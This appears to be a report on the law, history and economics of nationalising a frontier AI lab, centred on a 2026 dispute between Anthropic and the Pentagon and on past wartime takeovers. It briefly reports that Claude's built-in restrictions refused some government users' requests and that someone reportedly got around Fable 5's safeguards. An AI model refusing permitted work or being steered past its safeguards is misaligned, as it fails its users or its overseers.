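The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Just compensation usually means market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. When the government takes over a working business, it may owe for more than buildings and equipment. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner could also claim for the value of its customer routes. A lab's value lies mostly in its models, research and customers, so compensation could approach the price of the whole company, which for Anthropic is more than a trillion dollars.

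Owners can usually sue for compensation afterwards, so the duty to pay does not stop a takeover that Congress has authorised. But that duty makes it harder for a president to act alone. Justice William Douglas argued in the steel case that only Congress can authorise a seizure, because only Congress has the power to pay for it.

Ordinary regulation rarely requires compensation, even when it makes a company less valuable. To decide whether compensation is due, courts look at the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the kind of action the government took. A government can therefore tell a lab to tighten its security or delay a release for far less than it would cost to buy the lab. This is a strong legal reason to expect soft nationalisation before full ownership.

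### Are model weights property?

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) suggests that a government that copied a lab's weights might have to pay for them, even if the lab kept its own copy. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to be able to sell pesticides. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats them as property. Much of their value comes from others not having them, so an owner can suffer a loss while keeping the original.

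The Court's protection of Monsanto's data depended on when the company submitted it. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for material that companies marked as trade secrets, so using or disclosing that material in breach of the guarantee could be a taking. After 1978 the law set out in advance how the agency might use companies' data. A company that submitted data on those terms had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, so the government owed it no compensation.

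Labs keep the weights of their closed models secret and spend heavily to produce them, so those weights are probably trade secrets. If officials copied them, a lab would have a good claim for compensation. If Congress instead made access to the weights a published condition of releasing a frontier model, the government could argue that labs had accepted the bargain, as Monsanto did after 1978. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat the freedom to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit that the government can trade for property. It distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A dispute over weights could therefore depend on whether judges see a frontier model as a dangerous product or an ordinary one.

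### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute began with a contract with Anthropic, whose Claude models US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company's military terms allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with limits of this kind.

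That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defence), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

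Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so the Act's power over an AI lab remains untested.

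The Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. It more often uses this label for companies with suspected links to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

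### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two statutes, which had to be challenged in different courts. Anthropic challenged one label, along with the wider ban, before Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California. Challenges under the other statute go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In early rulings, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the label challenged there. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the appeals judges gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during a war than to one company's financial loss.

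The table compares the final rulings, using Lin's order for one and Stanciuc's (2026) account in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* for the appeals ruling. The third row gives the statutes' wording.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military purchasing | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
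| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Measures reviewed | Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the § 3252 label | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Chance to respond | Inadequate, with no urgency to excuse it | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest |
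| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims | The government won, 2–1 |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Section 3252 requires an adversary, while the 2018 law does not. An American company with a top-secret security clearance is hard to describe as an adversary, and Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252. Lin was also reviewing a broader measure, an attempt to cut Anthropic off from every agency and contractor, while the D.C. Circuit was deciding whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers.

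The judges also read the evidence differently. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to its models once they ran on military systems, and that the government had conceded they were no riskier than other AI models. She thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the government's case, because officials had treated Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger. The appeals court's majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation then under way. In the majority's view, a supplier can be a risk without intending harm, because its product may refuse a task at a critical moment.

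Hegseth's original ban covered any business with Anthropic, but the government had already narrowed the § 3252 label in court. Government lawyers accepted that the label would not stop a defence contractor from using Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse's evidence is that the full court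 has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018, which is a small sample. The September ruling stands until the full court acts.

If this power survives, the Pentagon will be able to exclude an AI supplier for refusing a contract term, with little interference from judges. Small developers that depend on defence contracts would find it harder to refuse such a term than Anthropic did, so the power could affect them most.

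### Control over release

The voluntary 30-day review that Trump ordered in June 2026 lets officials run classified tests on new models before release and protects the lab's confidential information. The order rejects any licence requirement. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it cannot impose new duties on private companies unless a statute supports it. Informal pressure may have much the same effect. According to the Cairo Review, several AI executives believe that the government now expects early access and regular consultation before major launches. Under *Monsanto*, a lab that handed over secrets in return for a promise of confidentiality would have a stronger claim in court if the government broke that promise.

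Export controls proved far more powerful. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department told the company to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone worldwide, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

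Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly alerted the officials. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad restriction. The government published no evidence. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision, and that nobody had settled who has the final say over a release.

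The directive's legal basis could be disputed, because the Commerce Department has traditionally distinguished between exporting software and letting a foreign customer use it remotely. But a lab would find an export restriction harder to fight than a supply-chain label, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court. The department can also restrict one company while leaving its rivals free to sell. If such a restriction lasted a long time, it would push the lab's customers towards competitors and could remove the lab from the frontier without the government buying any shares.

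### What would Congress have to pass?

Congress could restore the general requisition power that expired in 1953 or write a law for particular labs. The old power covered things such as equipment, supplies, materials and facilities, so a modern version would have to add software, model weights and company shares. It would also have to say whether the state was acquiring the company or only some of its assets, how to set the price, where the money would come from and who would run the result. For Anthropic, it would also need to deal with the founders' special share. No law could make the researchers stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment prohibits forced labour. Buying the company from willing shareholders would avoid most of these problems, but the government would still need money approved by Congress.

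Nothing that Congress has considered goes this far. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill uses the phrase "potential nationalization" about artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Cairo Review treats the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan. The same language appears in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. That bill would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and have the department propose options to Congress for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

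The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have a more immediate effect through its testing rules. Developers would have to take part in testing before deploying their most advanced models, and the Department of Energy could ask for code, training data and weights. Labs would know in advance that releasing a model meant giving the government access to it, much as pesticide companies did with their data after 1978, so the government might not have to pay for access to the weights.

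Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed tax, payable in shares, would transfer more ownership than either bill. Whether it legally counts as a tax matters because the government does not have to compensate people for taxes. The companies would almost certainly argue that demanding half the stock of a few named firms is a seizure of property, and the courts would have to decide whether it was a tax or a seizure.

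## What happened when governments took over strategic industries?

When governments took over strategic industries in the twentieth century, they usually got what they wanted at first. Trains ran, tyre factories had rubber and the atomic bomb worked. The effect on competition came later, when the state withdrew, and it mostly favoured companies that had worked closely with the government. Four of the takeovers described here were American and began during a world war. The fifth was the peacetime rescue of the British engine-maker Rolls-Royce.

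### The railways, 1917–1920

By late 1917 America's railways could not cope with the war. Loaded freight cars were backed up at the Atlantic ports, while the rest of the country was short of about 148,000. The several hundred companies that owned the network had voluntarily tried to run it as one system, but Cunningham (1929), in *Transportation*, notes serious doubt about whether antitrust law allowed this. The companies also could not borrow on reasonable terms, because their profits had been weak in most years since 1910.

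President Wilson took control of the railways on 26 December 1917 under a law Congress had passed the year before, so he had the statutory authority that Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills. The companies remained the owners. According to Financial History (2024), the government promised to pay them their average operating income for the three years to June 1917, keep their property in good repair and return it within 21 months of a peace treaty. It put experienced railway managers in charge and told them to set aside their own companies' interests. They pooled locomotives and terminals, overrode customers' choice of route and refused to dispatch freight until they knew someone could unload it.

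A year later the shortage of freight cars had become a small surplus, and the railways carried more in 1918 than in any earlier year, according to Financial History. The government raised fares and freight rates, but it also raised wages, and it lost $1.12 billion over 26 months, according to an official estimate in Time. Guaranteeing the companies' earnings for six months after the handover cost another $536 million.

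Customers and unions became less willing to accept restrictions once the fighting stopped. The Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, who ran the railways, wanted to keep control for five more years, but Congress returned them to their old companies on 1 March 1920, under a stronger regulator that could set rates and approve or block mergers. Cunningham calculates that the companies earned an average of 4.3% a year on their investment from 1921 to 1927, well below the 5.75% the regulator considered fair. Federal control had fixed a coordination problem, but it had hardly changed the industry's ownership or raised its profitability.

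### Wireless and the founding of RCA

The US government shut down or took over most private radio stations on 7 April 1917, the day after it declared war, according to White's *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)*. The Navy wanted secure communications, but it also had a problem with patents. In 1916 a court had ruled that the three-element vacuum tube, the best amplifier available, infringed a patent belonging to the Marconi company. Marconi could not make the tube either, because Lee de Forest held the patent on the third element.

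Before the war, the Navy made its suppliers responsible for defending it against patent claims, and they kept asking it to change its specifications to avoid lawsuits, according to the naval history on the website United States Early Radio History. During the war, the Navy took on the liability itself. Manufacturers could then combine the best inventions regardless of who owned them, and they made vacuum tubes in large numbers for the first time.

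The US Navy tried to make its control of radio permanent. It bought the Federal Telegraph Company's shore stations and most of those owned by American Marconi, a subsidiary of the British Marconi company. The New York Herald (1918) reported that this increased the number of naval stations from 58 to 111. But a House committee shelved a bill to give the Navy a monopoly in January 1919, and the government returned the remaining private stations to their owners by March 1920.

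Naval officers still did not want a British company, Marconi, to dominate American long-distance radio. Marconi was trying to get exclusive use of the Alexanderson alternator, a powerful transmitter made by General Electric that had carried much of the government's wartime traffic to Europe. It offered about $3 million for 24 of them and then another $1 million towards development costs, according to Howeth (1963), in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*. The Navy persuaded General Electric to refuse, and General Electric instead bought American Marconi and used it to create the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1919. RCA's rules limited foreign voting power to a fifth, and a naval officer represented the government at its board meetings.

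AT&T, Westinghouse and the United Fruit Company, which used radio to direct its banana ships, took shares in RCA and pooled their patents with it, ending the deadlock over vacuum tubes. Anyone who wanted to make a modern radio set then needed RCA's permission, and from 1927 competitors paid it a royalty of 7.5%. The government had secured American control of long-distance radio without owning any of RCA, but it had also helped to create a national champion. In 1930 another part of the government sued RCA and its owners under antitrust law, and a settlement two years later made General Electric and Westinghouse give up their shares.

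### How a contractor-operated plant works

In the Second World War the US government needed factories that few companies would pay for, since demand for their products might disappear when peace came. It therefore used contractor-operated plants. The government bought and owned the land, buildings and machinery, while a private company designed the plant, hired the workers and ran it. The government decided what the plant would make, took the output and bore the loss if the plant turned out to be useless.

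The company recovered its approved costs and usually received a fee as well. The parties set the fee in advance because Congress had banned fees calculated as a percentage of costs, which reward a contractor for spending more. The chemical company DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state, asked for a fee of one dollar because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War and it wanted to avoid the same accusation.

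Patent rights depended on the contract. Under one common form, a company owned what its staff invented and the government received a free licence to use it. Under another, officials decided who owned each invention. Atomic contracts generally used the second form, and the government kept the patents.

Know-how was harder to assign than patents, because most of what the operator's engineers learned about which processes failed, how to keep the equipment running and how to train new staff never appeared in a patent. A government that owned the plant could still replace the company running it. General Electric took over Hanford from DuPont in 1946, but this was practical only because most of the workforce stayed. The US Department of Energy still relies on this arrangement, with outside contractors running 16 of its 17 national laboratories.

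When a government sold its wartime plants, its choice of buyer could also change the industry. Before the Second World War, Alcoa made all the new aluminium in the United States, and the government hired it to build and run most of the extra wartime plants. After the war, officials sold or leased many of those plants to two other companies, Reynolds and Kaiser, and Alcoa agreed to license important patents to them without charge. This left the industry with three large producers instead of one. Reynolds and Kaiser would have struggled with either the plants or the patent licences alone.

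A state-owned data centre for frontier AI would be easier to transfer than an aluminium works, because several labs already know how to use one. But if a lab's employees trained models there under contract, the lab would keep most of what they learned, even if the state owned the machines and the model weights.

### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from about nine-tenths of its natural rubber supply, which the armed forces needed for equipment such as tyres and boats. Chemists already knew how to make a substitute from oil or alcohol, but American companies had made very little of it, partly because natural rubber was cheaper. Oil and tyre companies were also disputing the patents, many of which came from Germany.

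In December 1941 the main companies agreed to share their patents and technical results on synthetic rubber under a government programme. The government then paid about $700 million for some fifty plants, which tyre, chemical and oil companies ran. The programme chose one standard recipe for general-purpose rubber, so every factory could copy improvements from the others. Synthetic rubber output rose from less than 10,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 tons in 1944.

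The government was slow to sell the plants because officials wanted a reliable domestic supply, especially after the Korean War began in 1950. Congress did not pass a law to sell them until 1953, and most went to private buyers in 1955 for a total of more than $250 million. The large tyre companies bought several plants that they had been running for years. Oil companies such as Shell bought others, which left the industry with more independent producers than if the tyre companies had bought everything.

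Sharing technology was excellent for production, but it gave companies less reason to invent. A company that improved a process in a federal plant had to let its competitors use the improvement, so it had good reason to save its most original ideas for its own laboratories. The tyre companies Goodrich and Firestone announced synthetic versions of the natural rubber molecule in 1954 and 1955, just as the government was leaving the industry, and both had done the work privately.

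Canada founded Polymer Corporation in 1942 to produce rubber during the war and kept it in state ownership for decades. The company became a profitable exporter. It sold its rubber in a competitive world market, which probably made it easier for the government to leave commercial decisions to the company's managers.

### The atomic monopoly

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began in 1942 because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. The army owned the main sites and contractors ran most of them. DuPont made plutonium at Hanford, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman enriched uranium in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Nobody knew which method of producing bomb material would work, so the army paid for several at once. It spent about $2 billion and tested a bomb in July 1945, less than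 three years after it took over the programme.

Congress then made the wartime arrangement permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of almost all bomb-grade material and the plants that made it. The law banned patents on atomic weapons and on methods useful only for making that material. It also made information about these subjects secret by default, even if a private scientist had produced it without government help.

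The law's domestic monopoly excluded American companies but could not stop other countries from making atomic weapons. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949. The Soviet Union would have tried to build a bomb whatever Washington did. The law also ended most atomic cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime project, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

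The US Atomic Energy Commission was good at making weapons. The American stockpile grew from a handful of bombs in 1945 to more than a thousand by 1953. The commission made less progress with civilian electricity, and by the early 1950s officials and companies worried that other countries would build nuclear power stations first. The government's monopoly on nuclear technology was one reason for the delay, and cheap American coal was another.

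The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licence and patent civilian inventions. In 1957 the government limited what companies would have to pay after an accident, and it continued to own the nuclear fuel until 1964. The firms best placed to enter the industry already worked for the state. General Electric had run Hanford since 1946. Westinghouse had built the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, and it supplied the first large American civilian nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The two companies won most American reactor orders in the 1960s. Their reactors were cooled with ordinary water, as the Navy's were, and this became the usual design in most of the world.

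### What secrecy did to later invention

The atomic programme was unusually secret, so it is a poor guide to what milder restrictions would do. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied a much broader policy. From 1940 the US patent office could order inventors to keep their applications secret, and could suspend its examination of those applications until the orders ended. It issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications, on inventions ranging from radar to synthetic materials. Inventors could offer their inventions to the government but could not appeal against the orders.

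Most of the orders ended together on 30 November 1945, so an application from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for a few months. Officials tended to pick important inventions, and Gross used this difference in duration to separate the effect of secrecy from that selection. He found 8,475 of the secret applications in government records and compared those that became patents with other patents of the same type and year. He excluded Manhattan Project patents, which stayed secret much longer.

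Companies that had a large share of their wartime patent applications ordered secret were less likely to patent in the same fields afterwards, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without government research contracts reacted most. Some stopped patenting altogether. Companies may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead, but Gross thinks this is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because large companies reacted less even though they are usually better able to switch to trade secrets.

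Later inventors also built less on patents that had stayed secret for longer. Among companies without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945, which were secret for less time, were about 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the usual differences between years and types of technology. Gross found no such effect for government contractors. One likely reason is that contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. The gap in citations was largest among patents filed three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed later research but didn't permanently prevent it.

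Gross also searched DuPont's product catalogues for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but almost none of those from secret patents did. The difference had disappeared by 1949. This was partly a success for the government, because the secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. New technical words from secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945.

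The patent office still has this power but used it only 1,171 times among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015. Frontier labs rarely depend on patents and already keep their best methods secret, so patent orders would affect them little. Wider secrecy rules could still divide AI developers as Gross describes. Labs with government contracts and cleared staff could keep exchanging ideas, while small companies and universities lost access to research they needed. A three-year delay would also matter more in AI than it did in chemistry, because frontier models become outdated within months.

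### Rolls-Royce, 1971–1987

Rolls-Royce failed because of one engine, the RB211, which it agreed in 1968 to supply at a fixed price for Lockheed's new TriStar airliner. By late 1970 its estimate of the development cost had almost doubled, and each engine would cost more to make than Lockheed would pay for it. The company went into receivership in February 1971. Edward Heath's Conservative government had promised not to rescue failing businesses, but it bought the aero-engine business because the Royal Air Force and many airlines depended on Rolls-Royce engines.

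The government bought the assets from the receiver but not the company itself, so it was free to negotiate a higher price with Lockheed, which had no other engine ready for its aircraft. A state that waited for a frontier lab to go bankrupt could likewise take the weights and hire the staff without inheriting all the lab's computing contracts. It would need to move quickly, since the best staff could find other jobs while lawyers were still dividing up the company.

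The RB211 entered service in 1972, and later versions powered the Boeing 747 and 757. Rolls-Royce needed public money for years, but it also developed the technology behind the Trent engines it still sells. The government sold the company to the public in 1987 for about £1.4 billion and kept a golden share to prevent a foreign takeover. Rolls-Royce remains one of three Western companies that design the largest airliner engines, with General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. Without nationalisation, this competitor would probably have disappeared or become much smaller.

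### Are state-owned companies less efficient?

Most research finds that private companies perform better than state-owned ones. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001) surveys this work. In one study it covers, Boardman and Vining examined the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States in 1983 and found that those with full or partial state ownership were less profitable and less productive. Another study, of 23 international airlines from 1973 to 1983, estimated that moving from full state to full private ownership would raise productivity growth by 1.6 to 2 percentage points a year in the long run, while a partial sale would make little difference.

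The survey gives several reasons. Governments have aims other than profit, such as protecting jobs, and those aims change after elections. Managers face less supervision when millions of citizens own the company. A large state company also expects a rescue if it runs out of money, so it has less reason to control costs. But low profits do not always mean failure. The wartime railways lost more than a billion dollars but did what the government had taken them over to do.

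Comparisons of state-owned and private companies have a serious selection problem, because governments do not choose companies at random. They often nationalise a company because it is failing, as Britain did with Rolls-Royce. A comparison of Rolls-Royce with its American competitors in 1972 would have shown a weak state-owned company, but private managers had signed the contract that ruined it. Privatisation can also bias comparisons. Megginson and Netter warn that governments may privatise their healthiest companies first to make the policy look good, which leaves the weaker ones in state hands.

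A study by Kole and Mulherin, also in the survey, largely avoids this problem. During the Second World War the US government seized German and Japanese shareholdings in 17 American companies and held between 35% and 100% of their stock, in some cases for more than twenty years. It took the shares because of who owned them, regardless of the companies' condition. Kole and Mulherin found suitable private competitors to compare with only five of the companies, but those five performed about as well as their competitors. They operated in competitive industries, and the government behaved as a passive investor that planned to sell.

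The evidence suggests that state ownership does the most harm when the government protects a company from competition or uses it for political ends. A passive shareholding in one of several competing labs might therefore have little effect on that lab's performance. If the government fully controlled the only American lab, the risk would be much greater, because no competitor or threat of bankruptcy would force its managers to correct mistakes.

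### Which of these conditions does frontier AI share?

The wartime takeovers were easier to run and to end because the technical goal was fixed, the state was the main customer, and an end date was agreed early on. The table compares the five cases with frontier AI.

| Case | Fixed technical goal | State as main customer | Agreed end | Length of state control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Yes, clear the congestion | No, but war traffic had priority | Yes, 21 months after a peace treaty | 2 years |
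| Wireless | Partly, reliable military links | Yes | Yes, the end of the emergency | 3 years |
| Synthetic rubber | Yes, a known recipe in huge quantities | Yes, during the war | No | 13 years |
| Atomic energy | Yes, a working bomb | Yes | No | 12 years to the law that allowed private reactors |
| Rolls-Royce | Yes, finish the RB211 | No, it also served airlines | No | 16 years |
| Frontier AI | No, each model needs a better successor | No, labs have thousands of business customers | None proposed | – |

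The two takeovers with an agreed end finished within about three years, while each of the other three lasted more than a decade, though five cases are too few to prove a rule. A takeover's goal may matter even more than whether it has an agreed end. The rubber programme could standardise on one recipe because good tyres did not require frequent changes to the rubber. A government that standardised on one way of training AI models could produce many of them cheaply and still fall behind as methods improved.

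Frontier AI does share other features with these industries. It needs enormous investment in scarce equipment, only a few organisations know how to do it well, and armed forces want the results. A government could also set a narrower goal like the wartime ones, such as a model that finds weaknesses in military software. The armed forces would be its only customer, and a lab could build it in a state-owned data centre without giving up the rest of its business. This would resemble the rubber plants much more than the nationalisation of a whole lab.

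Keeping staff at a nationalised AI lab would be harder than it was at the Manhattan Project. Many of the project's scientists believed they were in a race with Hitler, and they expected to return to their universities afterwards. AI researchers could leave for a competitor immediately unless the government had taken over the competitors too. Rivalry with China is also unlikely to end on a particular date, as a war does, so Congress would have to write a deadline into any takeover law and then resist extending it.

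## What would happen to a frontier lab after nationalisation?

A government that nationalised a frontier lab could have its current models within days by copying files and taking over contracts, but it might lose the ability to build good successors within a year. To stay at the frontier, the lab would need to keep its researchers and customers, and officials cannot stop researchers from resigning or customers from switching to a competitor.

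### Which parts of a lab can change hands?

| Part of the lab | Can the government take it? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, by copying the files | Competitors release better models within months |
| Code and research records | Yes | Outsiders may not understand them without the engineers who wrote them |
| Training data | Mostly | New data from users dries up if customers leave |
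| Chips | Only the few the lab owns | Cloud companies own the rest |
| Cloud contracts | Yes, if it buys the whole company | It has to pay the bills, and some suppliers can withdraw |
| Staff | No | They can resign and join a competitor |
| Customers | Only their existing contracts | Many can leave at short notice |

A government that nationalised Anthropic would get very little hardware. Tully reports that the company spent $482 million on capital projects in the first half of 2026, while its computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone. Anthropic has started to buy chips for some data centres that other companies operate, so a government that took it over later might get more.

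If the government bought the whole company, the cloud contracts would normally continue, because the customer would legally be the same company. Some suppliers could still leave. InterCapital describes a deal under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice. SpaceX has its own lab, so it could end the deal and use the capacity to compete. Moving the work to a government data centre would not be simple, because Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and engineers have to adapt the training software to each type.

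### Why a seized model loses value

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, predicts that a model the government took from a lab would stop being the best closed model within about three months. Within a year, it might be worse than a model a skilled hobbyist could run at home. The forecast fits the measured gap of roughly half a year between the best American models and the best open-weight ones.

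An older model can still be useful to armed forces, which often prefer a reliable system to the newest one. A model that sorts supply requests, for example, does not need replacing every quarter. In hacking, though, a country whose model is six months old may miss security flaws that its opponent's model can find.

To build a successor, the government would need knowledge that employees have never written down. A lab has to keep changing its process, whereas a steelworks can follow a known one. Researchers sometimes cannot explain at first why one training run went well and another failed, and they base expensive decisions on small experiments. In jhallard's view, a handful of specialists can determine whether a lab leads or trails, and even they do well only in the right team. Money and compute were apparently not enough for Meta. It had plenty of compute and hired researchers from OpenAI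 and Google DeepMind on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but jhallard did not count it among the top labs in early 2026.

These specialists can leave easily, because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Some also chose their employer for its stated mission, which a takeover might change.

### From a contract dispute to a failing lab

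The February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the starting point for a thought experiment in jhallard's essay. It traces how growing pressure on one lab could ruin it:

1. The Pentagon forces the lab to supply an existing model without restrictions on its use. The model soon falls behind, so officials ask for the newest one.
2. The lab supplies the new model, but it refuses some military requests because of the way the lab trained it.
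3. The government makes the lab retrain the model without those refusals. Unhappy employees work less hard, and the job takes twice as long as usual.
4. Three or four important people resign within a month, probably starting with those who work on making models behave as intended. Managers have to reorganise their teams, which delays other projects.
5. Investors worry that the state will take the lab's technology and become less willing to fund it. The lab struggles to pay for computing it has already ordered.
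6. The government guarantees the lab's commitments, because its failure would also hurt the cloud companies. In return it demands board seats and more classified work, which only staff with security clearances can do.
7. Employees' shares lose value, so those who joined for the money leave too. Customers move to better products, and the government is left in control of a lab that has fallen behind.

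The decline speeds up because a lab's advantages normally reinforce each other. Customers' use of a model provides data for training the next one, their payments attract investors, and a better coding model helps researchers work faster. A lab that starts to fall behind gets less data and investment, and its research slows relative to its competitors'.

### Did this happen to Anthropic in 2026?

The first two steps resemble the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act and Claude's refusals of some government requests. But officials then changed suppliers instead of forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude. By June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026).

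Investors did not leave Anthropic after the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. The company had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion a few weeks before the label, according to Kalkine, an investment site. In late May it raised another $65 billion at about $965 billion, according to Particle News. Even on Bhuiyan's lower figure of $1.3 trillion, it ended its first day on the stock market worth more than three times its value before the dispute. Demand for AI was rising quickly, so the dispute may still have done damage. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reports Anthropic's warning during the court case.

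Anthropic also depended less on new investment than the lab in the scenario. By late October it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. It could have survived for a long time without new investors, though its computing commitments are several times its cash.

Total sales also kept growing. Particle News puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $14 billion in February and $47 billion by the start of June. The number of business customers worth more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Some potential customers may still have stayed away. In March the law firm Willkie (2026) told defence contractors that it could not rule out government action against companies that kept dealing with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the company's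 prospectus, the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contract protections.

The export restriction in June hurt customers more directly. Legion LegalTech, a Californian maker of legal drafting software, had Canadian developers who lost access to Fable 5. The company then filed a federal complaint arguing that the government had no authority to cut them off, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. A nationalised lab would have to convince businesses that they would not lose access in the same way.

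Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is poor evidence of how staff would react to nationalisation. Jacob Coxon, a prominent researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, but over the danger of advanced AI, not the Pentagon's demands. Because Anthropic refused those demands, its researchers never had to choose between retraining Claude for autonomous weapons and resigning. A takeover that replaced the managers who refused would test their loyalty much more.

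Staff may also become less important. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. As jhallard accepts, this could undermine the whole scenario. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but a government could more easily control one where 15 executives supervise automated research, because it can replace the executives. If the government waited, it might therefore get a lab that could survive a takeover. But a lab with research that automated might also be moving fast enough to frighten officials into acting early.

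### What would a healthy lab cost?

A buyer of a whole listed company usually has to pay more than the market price to persuade shareholders to sell. At a 30% premium, a lab worth $1.3 trillion would cost $1.69 trillion. The government would almost certainly borrow the money. Ten-year US Treasury bonds mostly yielded between 4% and 5% from 2023 to 2025. The table uses a rate of 4.5% and compares the interest with the roughly $900 billion that Congress authorised for national defence in fiscal year 2026.

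| Case | Market value | Price with 30% premium | Yearly interest at 4.5% | Interest as share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
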